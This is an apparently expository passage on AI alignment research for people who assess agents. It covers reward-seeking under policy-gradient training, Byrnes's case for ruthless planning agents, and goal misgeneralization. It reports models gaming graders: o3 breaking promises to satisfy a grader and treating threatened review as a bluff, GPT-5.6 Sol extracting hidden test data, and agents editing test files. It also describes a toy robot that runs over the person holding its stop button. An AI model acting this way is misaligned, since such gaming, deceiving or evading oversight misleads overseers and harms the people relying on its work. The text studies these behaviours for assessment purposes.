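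| The network uses it to choose | Editing a prediction changes the action as expected, and random edits of the same size rarely do | A successful probe |
| The network uses it to compare alternatives | The network represents the outcomes of at least two actions, and making one outcome worse shifts the choice to the other | An edit that inserts the preferred action directly |

Only the last finding would show that an agent is model-based in the decision-time sense. The Sokoban player comes closest to showing this. Its arrows predict what it will do and where the boxes will go, and editing them changes its route. But the probes detect the agent's plan, but not what would have happened on the routes it rejected. A more direct test of whether the agent compares routes would be to make the network represent a box as getting stuck on the short route, without inserting any arrows for the long one,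 and check whether the agent switches to the long route.

The same approach could settle the question about the coding agent, if the developer provides its weights. The assessor first looks for an internal prediction that a full test run will close the customer's shop for ten minutes. If the agent goes back to full runs when that prediction is removed, it was using the prediction. The assessor then restores it and changes the prediction for the quick check to an hour's closure. An agent that compares outcomes should now choose the full run as the lesser harm, whereas one that follows the rule "avoid anything harmful" should avoid both. If the assessor can't find the prediction, the test is inconclusive, because the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

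## Deciding whether arguments about model-free training apply

The Sokoban player learned to plan under a model-free algorithm, and the plans researchers found in it concerned boxes and routes, not reward. This doesn't settle whether model-free training can also make an agent pursue reward for its own sake. An agent that did so would be riskier because it would have a motive to deceive whoever scores it or to tamper with the scoring. According to one well-known argument, model-free training usually doesn't produce such agents. People often cite this argument as reassurance about language models.

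### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In Turner's example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

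Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the reward strengthens its responses to those things. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward. But nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

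Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favors agents that reach red objects as much as agents that seek reward. This refutes the objection that selection must produce reward optimizers, but it doesn't show which of the possible aims an agent will end up with.

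Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent can do, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. He has since said that only his analysis was limited to these methods, and that the post's lesson applies more broadly.

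### One step of policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of storing values. In the simplest version, each step follows the rule

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log probability.

The parameters are the network's weights. The baseline is roughly the reward the agent usually gets, and the advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The gradient of the log probability is the direction in which to move the weights to make the sampled action more probable.

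Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number for each, a and b. It chooses A with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent samples A and does better than usual, with an advantage of 1. The gradient is 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. With a step size of 0.1, a rises to 0.05 and b falls to −0.05, and the probability of A becomes 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5%. If the advantage had been −1, the probability of A would have fallen to about 47.5%.

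This calculation doesn't use the reward for B, so the step would have been the same even if that reward had been 1,000. An action that the agent never samples can still become more or less likely, because probabilities have to add up to 100% and different actions share weights in a large network, but its own reward doesn't influence the change. A planner that scores outcomes by reward could predict the 1,000 and choose B at its first opportunity.

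The same rule applies to language models. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a 2026 survey, treats the language model as the agent and lists policy-gradient and actor-critic methods for training it. Actor-critic methods also train a second network to estimate value. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), each token is an action, and the situation is the question plus the answer so far. If every sampled answer earns a reward of 0 and the baseline is the average reward, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change.

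*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies how much a behavior's starting probability matters by giving base models different initial probabilities of producing a chosen quotation. The researchers set this probability by fine-tuning a model on a mixture, such as 20% target quotation and 80% random film dialogue, and then apply rewards.

### Does AlphaZero optimize reward?

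Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree about whether AlphaZero, taken as its network and search together, optimizes reward. Gwern argues that search corrects the network's mistakes. A large enough search tree reaches the real end of every game, so the true results replace the network's estimates. On this view, the network is only a cache that saves computation. Gwern points out that game programs of this type will give up pieces or territory while ahead to make a win more certain, because their reward depends on winning, not the margin.

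Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from searching directly over reward. He denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because its search mostly relies on a network that learned to evaluate positions. That network may rate positions highly for features that accompanied winning in past games.

How well Turner's and Gwern's descriptions fit the program depends on the position. Suppose that in the opening, the search examines 100 continuations of a move, and 10 reach the end of the game while the network scores the other 90. The average then consists mostly of learned estimates, so Turner's description can apply. A few moves before checkmate, nearly all the continuations may end in an actual win, loss or draw, and Gwern's description could then apply.

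Even if Gwern is right, AlphaZero isn't clearly a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. Its search covers the board and the rules but not the computer that records the score, so it never examines a future in which it gets the reward without winning.

Gwern's argument also depends on the search having true results at the ends of its branches. A coding scaffold has these if it runs the real tests on each candidate program. The scaffold that proposed lying to the bank about a kettle has only a language model's guesses, so more search wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to the true reward.

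Seth Herd thinks Turner's argument does not cover the agents most worth worrying about. He expects highly capable agents to predict outcomes and choose those with the most expected reward, unless their developers take great care to prevent it. He argues that people also optimize for reward, but badly, and uses this to explain an apparent counterexample: people plan, yet many say they would refuse a machine that offered a simulated life of perfect experiences. They picture the family they would leave behind, and this vivid image outweighs many pleasant but fainter predictions. Herd offers this as theory, not as an experimental result, and it is hard to test because almost any refusal of reward could count as a miscalculation.

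### Why language models are a harder case

Two reservations in Turner's original post have become more important because developers of current language-model agents start from pretrained models and train them on many kinds of task. Turner had not analyzed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model. He also allowed that training on many kinds of task might strengthen reasoning about reward, because such reasoning could help with all of them.

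The trash robot did not think about the button while it was earning rewards. A language model has read about graders, benchmarks and hidden tests, so on an ordinary programming task it may write "the grader probably checks only the output". If the attempt containing that sentence succeeds, the update makes similar sentences more probable. Turner himself describes this as the most direct route to a reward optimizer, in which an agent already makes some decisions to get reward and training strengthens that way of deciding.

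A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a forum post about how reward-seeking emerges, explains why varied training might favor this route. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and each task has its own shortcut. Training can strengthen any one shortcut in at most 1,000 attempts, but working out what the grader checks could earn reward in all 20,000. The advantage depends on whether strengthening that reasoning on one task also strengthens it on the others.

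OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, increased during a real training run. It examined versions of the reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The increase appeared in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. In one alignment test, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't account for the whole increase. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

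Yet successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, remained very rare in training over the same period. So rewarded cheating probably didn't cause the growth in reasoning about graders. Thinking about what a grader checks can also help an honest attempt, for example by reminding the model to use the required format.

Azarbal and colleagues, including Turner, give a further reason not to judge training only by the behavior it rewards. They report in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* that training can increase reward hacking even if every outcome is labeled correctly. About 50% of the reasoning traces in their training data mentioned a test case, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests. Training on honest solutions may therefore still teach a model to aim at the tests. This fits Turner's view that what matters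 is the reasoning that training strengthens.

### What cheating reveals about motive

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found in June that its main measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. This measurement, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

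| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

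These exploits took several steps and depended on the details of the task, so a fixed routine such as "skip the failing test" is a poor explanation. But either a general learned strategy of looking for the tests or planning for reward could produce them. METR set out mainly to measure ability, not motive. It also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post, explains that rewarded behavior doesn't reveal a model's motive, because three different kinds of motive could earn the same score in training. A model might pursue reward or something closely tied to it. It might seek reward temporarily to gain influence for some other goal. Or it might have a collection of narrower tendencies, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases and flattering users. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*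 adds that calling a model reward-seeking is a way of predicting its choices, and doesn't imply that its network contains a separate mechanism for motivation.

Models also differ in how readily they apply a learned cheat to new problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family extended the hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

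### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set the grader's wishes against those of other people. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how a model behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

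This is a revaluation test that changes what the model believes will earn reward. The researchers put the information into the weights because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 sided with the user because it recognized such a conflict as a test.

In the main task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and can then finish its programming job only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from the capabilities stage, with about 300 attempts in each condition.

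| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

A model that ignored the grader would break its promise equally often in both columns, so on average it would do what the grader rewarded in 50% of attempts. The early version did so in 58% of attempts, and the late version in 89%. In the right-hand column, which comes close to Turner's test, the late version left the task unfinished in 91% of attempts, although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done and that only the grader rewarded honesty. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, as Højmark and colleagues suspect, so the difference between the columns is better evidence than either column alone.

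The same trend appeared in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during training. Its responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. These conflicts serve as a control, because a model that had merely become better at absorbing the documents should have responded more strongly to them too.

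To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

The method also helps distinguish a narrow habit of cheating from a general concern with grading. Redwood Research had rewarded two models for passing tests until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a certain style when the grader preferred it than when the grader preferred the alternative. With the hacking training, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing them can't explain GPT-OSS-120B's increase. Habit is a more plausible explanation for Kimi K2.5's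 hacking, though its increase may have been small because the documents were about the graders and leadership of OpenAI, a different company from the one that made it.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler conflict. The model gets an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the grader rewards the other kind. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3. It could do so even when the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure, very hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint after they told it that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some attempts it dismissed the threat of review as a bluff.

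A model that had learned only fixed responses to familiar words couldn't decode an unfamiliar hint. But this model may be following a flexible learned rule, "find out what is graded and do that", without comparing the outcomes of alternative answers. The researcher who discusses these results cautions that nobody can yet tell whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

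### Reward-seeking, exploiting habits, or neither

Reward-seeking explains the behavior of the late version of o3 better than habit does, at least on the tests described here. Its choices changed with its beliefs about the grader, and it sometimes sacrificed what its instructions or developers asked for. On those tests, it comes close to being a reward optimizer by Turner's behavioral definition. The result undermines the inference that an agent trained by policy gradient won't pursue reward, but it doesn't contradict Turner's account of how reward changes a network.

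That conclusion may not apply to released models. The evidence for change over time comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without safety training. In a test designed to tempt the model to falsify records, OpenAI found that misaligned actions fell from 95.2% in the late version to 0.7% in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell whether the model learned to act well for better reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

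Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training supports a different concern. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, and prompts that present the cheating as acceptable during training partly prevented this. But harmful behavior elsewhere is not evidence of seeking reward on its own. OpenAI ran some of the study's tests on its capabilities-trained o3 and found no misaligned behavior, even though that model reasoned a great deal about reward, so seeking reward and behaving harmfully elsewhere can evidently occur separately.

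METR's results show that GPT-5.6 Sol exploits graders, but not why. An assessor who finds a coding agent deleting failing tests also doesn't know why it does so, and can learn more from revaluation tests that change what earns the score.

| Change | If the agent has a habit of deleting tests | If the agent seeks the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|
| A separate check now decides the score, and the agent knows it | It still deletes the tests | It leaves the tests alone and concentrates on the separate check |
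| The tests are locked, but a file of expected answers is readable | It tries to delete them, then does the job or fails | It looks for another exploit and may copy the answers |
| The grader now penalizes a harmless style that the user requested | It keeps to the requested style | It drops the style |

An agent that simply tries to do what the user wants should leave the tests alone in the first two cases and keep the requested style in the third. If the agent appears to want approval, the assessor should repeat the changes, varying where the information appears and how it is worded, because an agent that recognizes it is being assessed may choose whatever it expects the assessor to reward.

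## Deciding whether arguments about brain-like planning agents apply

Steven Byrnes argues that any AI able to go far beyond human knowledge will be ruthless by default, meaning that it will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its own ends and won't care whether people live or die. His argument is mainly about brain-like AGI, which he considers profoundly different from today's language models. Whether the argument also applies to a particular language-model agent depends on which of its premises hold for that agent.

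### Five premises and two ways forward

Byrnes set out the argument in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. It comes down to five premises:

1. An AI that runs innovative companies for years or invents new sciences can't be acting at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice: the AI imitates skilled people, or it relies on consequentialism, which selects actions for the outcomes they bring about.
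3. Consequentialist methods produce ruthless agents unless the designers take special care to prevent it.
4. Nobody yet knows how to write an objective that would prevent it.
5. Going arbitrarily far beyond human data takes consequentialism.

Byrnes concludes that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence and another kind of system will overtake them. If someone instead changes them so that they can go far beyond human data, he thinks the change will make them ruthless too. He expects a new kind of system but thinks the danger is the same either way. Some researchers are already working on alternatives. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed describe their goal as a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

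The argument applies to the language-model agent that an assessor has to judge today only to the extent that developers have already changed that agent in the way Byrnes describes. This is true even if another kind of system does overtake language models.

Byrnes applies the word "consequentialism" to both planning and reinforcement learning, but reward training can produce an agent that doesn't plan. Evidence that reward shaped an agent is therefore not by itself evidence that the agent can invent a new way to deceive someone.

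### Why a search ignores people by default

In his interview with Byrnes, Liron describes a toy model from a slide deck by Jaan Tallinn. A robot moves boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button, and the robot's search finds a higher-scoring plan in which it runs the person over.

Suppose the robot earns a point for each of ten boxes, and there is a 20% chance that the person stops it after five. Leaving the person alone earns 9 points on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5), and running the person over earns 10. A 2-point penalty for running someone over lowers that to 8, so the robot leaves the person alone. But if the penalty depends on a camera that catches only 40% of cases, running the person over earns 9.2 points on average (10 − 0.4 × 2), and the search selects it again. Byrnes describes this sort of shift when he says that such methods turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad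 to get caught lying".

His evidence is the experience of people who built planners and reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Such cases are good evidence that optimization exploits gaps in an objective, but weaker evidence about how an agent would treat people if it understood them, since there are no people in Tetris.

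One commenter on Byrnes's argument objects that a planner maximizes its own internal evaluation, which could respond to learned concepts such as obedience or promise-keeping. The commenter acknowledges that a long search may find plans that the agent rates as very obedient but that aren't. Any planner that works in the real world has to avoid exploiting errors in its own model, so the techniques that make planners competent might help keep such values intact, though nobody in the discussion offers a test of this.

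### People plan without being ruthless

The most obvious counterexample is people, who plan and learn from reward but mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts the example and attributes this to innate social drives. One of them, which he calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, makes people favour thoughts and actions that their friends and idols would approve of, even when nobody is watching.

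Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join unless they already want some. Most people also feel some desire to fit in, or pity Ahmed if he looks sad. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn only the facts unless its developers build something like a social drive into its reward function.

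The human example therefore shows that consequentialist agents need not be ruthless, though they could still be ruthless by default. Byrnes takes it as a sign that a solution probably exists. He is not certain, because a kind character might depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and developers could hardly reproduce those conditions.

Other commenters think the solution may be easier to find. One argues that evolution favoured sincere people because people are good at spotting fakes and keeping up a false front takes effort. Developers could put similar pressure on an AI by watching everything it does, running experiments on it and examining its internal activity. Byrnes replies that a clever ruthless agent can copy any act of kindness that benefits it, so it should score at least as well as a sincere agent. Training against signs of scheming inside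 the network would also train the network to hide them.

His point about copying shows at most that the ruthless agent can earn as much reward as the other kind, unless it also finds chances to cheat without being punished. When two kinds of agent earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on which kind the network resembled at the start, and a language model is first trained on human text.

### Reward and the share of ruthless behaviour

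Byrnes draws this starting point as a pie chart with three slices: nice behaviour that stays nice when circumstances change, nice behaviour that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. He redraws the chart after each later stage of training. His diagram has no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

| After this stage | Nice and stays nice | Nice until it can profit from betrayal | Other |
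|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| Preference training | 90% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 80% | 16% | 4% |

Preference training removes most of the bad replies, but raters can't tell the two kinds of nice behaviour apart, so the ratio between them stays at 20 to 1. Outcome-based training rewards success by whatever means work, and in the invented figures the ratio falls to 5 to 1.

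Byrnes bases the diagram on his general argument and on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and he calls it oversimplified. He suggests thinking of an exchange rate between competence and niceness, in which developers lose some niceness for each gain in competence. Fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating reduces this loss, but he doubts that the loss can reach zero, because an agent could pursue almost any aim better by secretly gathering resources.

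The tests of o3 fit only part of this picture. The model grew more inclined to follow its grader, but later training nearly eliminated misaligned actions in one test. In the interview, Byrnes himself says that developers have more or less learned to limit the damage from the small amount of reward training they add. The diagram is therefore a reason to compare a model before and after reward training, but it doesn't predict the result.

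Several commenters expect the human-like starting point to last. One puts the chance above 50% that very capable agents will stay nice if they get initial and continuing character training, which teaches a model to act as a particular good character, but is less sure about superintelligence. Liron describes a related view he often hears in debates, that the friendly part of the model will steer and discard harmful plans however powerful the rest becomes. Byrnes grants that this may work while reward is only a "sprinkling" on top of imitation, but he disagrees about what happens when an AI has to rewrite most of what it knows.

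### Inventing science in a sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain this disagreement. Someone puts millions of language models into a sealed box with a virtual world to explore, gives them no new training data, and opens the box after the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes asks whether the models will have invented new sciences, and then further sciences that build on those. People did something like this without textbooks from outside, and with brains that have hardly changed in 30,000 years.

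The models would have to store their discoveries somewhere. Byrnes doubts that whole new fields could stay in the context window, the text a model can take in at one time, so he thinks the weights would have to keep changing. There must then be some way to select which new ideas go into the weights. The models can't rely on human examples for this, because no human has worked in the new field. If they keep whatever seems right, their mistakes accumulate. If each idea builds on the one before and 1% of accepted ideas are wrong, a chain of 300 ideas would be free of error only about 5% of the time, unless the models corrected some of them. Byrnes concludes that the box works only if it keeps the ideas that lead to good results. This consequentialist selection would, over the centuries, replace what the models had learned from people.

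A commenter replies that people invent things, so a model that fails in the box is a poor imitator, and a better one would copy people's inventiveness as well as their restraint. Byrnes answers with the example of Joe, a student who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe as he was before that month or after it. But Byrnes thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, without learning how to make sense of a subject that nobody has written about.

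He suggests a smaller experiment in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and ask it hard questions that the textbooks don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail because a network has a fixed number of layers to interpret the text before it produces each token, and the later concepts make no sense until the earlier ones do. A student's brain changes over the weeks she can spend on the early chapters, but the model's weights stay the same when it rereads the book.

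One respondent thinks written reasoning could get around this limit. The model could write itself an explanation of a matrix, build on it when producing later tokens, and learn through reward which explanations help most. Byrnes considers such notes no different from more textbook text. He says nobody has run the experiment. A central premise of his argument therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as reports that models struggle with unusual private codebases.

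Another dispute is whether new learning must erase the old. Suppose each round of updates replaces 1% of whatever determines the model's behaviour. About 37% of pretraining's influence would remain after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. But if developers devoted a tenth of each round to character training, that training's share of the influence would settle near 10% instead of falling to zero.

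Byrnes doubts that this would work, because character training itself relies on human text. A model that describes itself as honest tends to act honestly because people who write such things usually do. If everyone who promised honesty in the training text had then lied, character training would teach the model to lie. As further training moves the weights away from their pretrained state, there is less reason to expect the model to act as it describes itself. Developers could use a judge whose weights never change, but under strong training the model would learn to fool the judge, and weak training might not correct the model's behavior. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats this as a research problem and proposes work on making the assistant's character hard to override even when someone retrains the weights directly.

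### The case that current methods are enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Byrnes thinks language models can't become one if that means inventing new fields over many years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei sees some evidence that continual learning (learning that continues after deployment) is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

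In March 2026, the respondent who defended written reasoning made a more detailed case in the same debate. They argued that continued scaling might produce real continual learning, and that reward training could select for it, even if inefficiently. They added that automating AI research might require less continual learning than inventing linear algebra does, because the field already has well-developed concepts, the models have learned them, and many improvements need little that is new. The respondent accepted that a language model might fail in the sealed box, but denied that this would keep it from being very capable.

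*Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly predicts that longer contexts and better notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also gives an example of what can go wrong, in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context in July 2026.

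Byrnes partly concedes this in the interview, saying that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do and that he has no firm view on whether taking over the world requires inventing new fields. If the respondent is right, an agent could automate a great deal of research while relying mostly on human text. Byrnes's argument would then give no reason to call that agent either ruthless or safe.

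### Three conditions to check

An assessor can check whether an agent has the features the argument depends on, but can't settle what superintelligence requires. The argument applies more strongly if the agent's weights keep changing and results determine those changes, if the agent searches for actions that score well on an explicit objective, and if it relies little on human demonstrations, including human text.

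| System | Results keep changing its weights | It searches over an explicit objective | It depends on human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in use, with fixed weights and a simple scaffold | No | Sometimes, in its written reasoning | Heavily |
| The same agent during reward training | Yes, until training ends | Sometimes, in its written reasoning | Heavily at first, perhaps less later |
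| Web agent in a search scaffold such as WebDreamer | No | Yes | Heavily, for its proposals and predictions |
| Model that learns by self-distillation | Its weights change, but results don't select the changes | Not by design | Yes, directly |
| AlphaZero during training | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries for agents in use reflect normal practice. Developers usually freeze a model before they release it, so it learns nothing from its conversations with users (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026).

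Self-distillation shows why the assessor has to ask what selects the updates as well as whether there are any. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of a model gets a task and an expert's demonstration, another copy gets only the task, and training moves the second copy's predictions towards the first's. The weights keep changing without any explicit reward. But the method needs the expert's demonstrations, so on its own it would make little progress in the sealed box.

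AlphaZero meets all three conditions but poses no threat, because it searches only over positions in a board game. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips. The assessor should therefore also record how much of the world the agent's predictions cover and its actions can affect.

None of the language-model agents in the table meets all three conditions. The closest realistic case would be a search scaffold whose developer regularly retrains the model on successful runs. Each release would have fixed weights, but the results of its runs would shape later releases, and a growing share of the training data would come from the agent itself. An assessor who examined one release at a time could miss this trend.

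Byrnes has also named three findings that would count against his view, each involving a model that is not ruthless. He would definitely be confused by such a model if developers had trained it with outcome rewards alone and no pretraining. He would probably be confused if reward had made the model's written reasoning unrecognizable in any language. He might be confused if its answers were astronomically improbable for the base model, say one in 10¹⁰⁰, however cleverly researchers sampled from the base model. He adds that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. An assessor can check an existing agent for the last two conditions, and either would suggest that human text explains less of what the agent does.

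If the weights keep changing after release, a single assessment soon goes out of date. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many alignment techniques assume one unchanging base model. An assessment can also go out of date when the weights are fixed, because agents can share notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how goals could spread between copies through a common memory. The assessor should keep a copy of the agent as first tested, including its stored notes, and run the same tests on that copy and the current agent after each substantial update.

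## Predicting how the agent fails in unfamiliar situations

Assessors often use the labels "model-based" and "model-free" to predict how an agent will fail out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those it met in training. They usually predict that a model-based agent will skilfully pursue the wrong goal, while a model-free agent will break down or act in ways that serve no goal.

Both halves of the prediction are plausible. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes Rohin Shah's suggestion that we can predict what a goal-directed agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal. This approach suits a planner, because a planner can find new actions when its surroundings change. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post summarising Beren Millidge's views, supports the half about model-free agents by arguing that a policy learned without a model may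 be optimal for one reward function and do very badly under another.

### Four combinations

*2-D Robustness*, a forum post, describes two distinct ways a trained system can fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. Researchers now usually call them capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently, and goal misgeneralization, in which it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Both model-based and model-free agents can fail in either way.

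| | Competent failure | Incompetent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | It predicts outcomes accurately but scores them badly, like the shopping agent that gets a refund by lying to the bank | It expects a command to copy a database, but in this version of the software the command erases it |
| Model-free agent | It runs skilfully to the end of a game level and ignores the coin it was meant to collect | It repeats a memorised path from a new starting point and gets stuck |

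Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain two ways a planner can fail when it learns both its transition model and a reward model, which here scores predicted outcomes. If the transition model is wrong, the planner mispredicts what its actions will do and fails incompetently, even though it compared outcomes before acting. If the reward model is biased, the planner competently pursues the wrong goal.

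Improving the transition model can therefore make competent failure more common. Suppose a biased reward model gives an agent a harmful aim in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the agent achieves 30% of its aims, harmful or not. It then fails competently in 30 tasks, by achieving a harmful aim, and fails to achieve its aim in another 700, for a total of 730 failures. If a better transition model raises its success rate to 90%, total failures drop to 190, but 90 of these are competent failures.

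### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known counterexample to the usual prediction comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO, a model-free policy-gradient method, to train agents on the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

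The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent had earned it only by reaching the coin. But going right had always earned the same reward as going for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

The agent sometimes runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent in the study, which kept learning from the test levels without any information about reward, did go back for coins it had passed.

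Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent was aiming for. The critic, PPO's network for estimating value, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. So the agent wasn't pursuing the positions its critic rated highest. A planner that used this critic to score outcomes would probably have stopped at the wall, so the same training run could have produced two different competent failures, depending on how the finished system chose its actions.

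The experiment refutes the claim that model-free training produces only incompetent failures. It doesn't show whether the network planned internally, as the Sokoban player did, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that it planned. A learned tendency to move right and jump over obstacles would be enough to produce the failure.

### What predicts the kind of failure

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for competent failure, neither of which is about planning. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new places, and a simpler aim must match the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Without enough variety, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions, which stop working when anything moves.

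The right variety in training can also prevent the failure. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, which taught the agent to get past obstacles but not to look for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

An agent that fails incompetently after one change may fail competently after another. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues cause an incompetent failure in CoinRun by altering the contrast of the agent's view. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that fails in both ways. It was trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could learn by following an expert partner. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in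 the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles, even though it could see the negative rewards it was collecting, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

Shah and colleagues found a milder case in Gopher, a language model that had received no reinforcement learning. Each of the ten worked examples in their prompt required the model to ask for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When asked for 6 + 2, the model first asked "What's 6?" It could still converse and add, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question. An agent that learns its abilities by imitation can therefore also keep them while doing the wrong thing.

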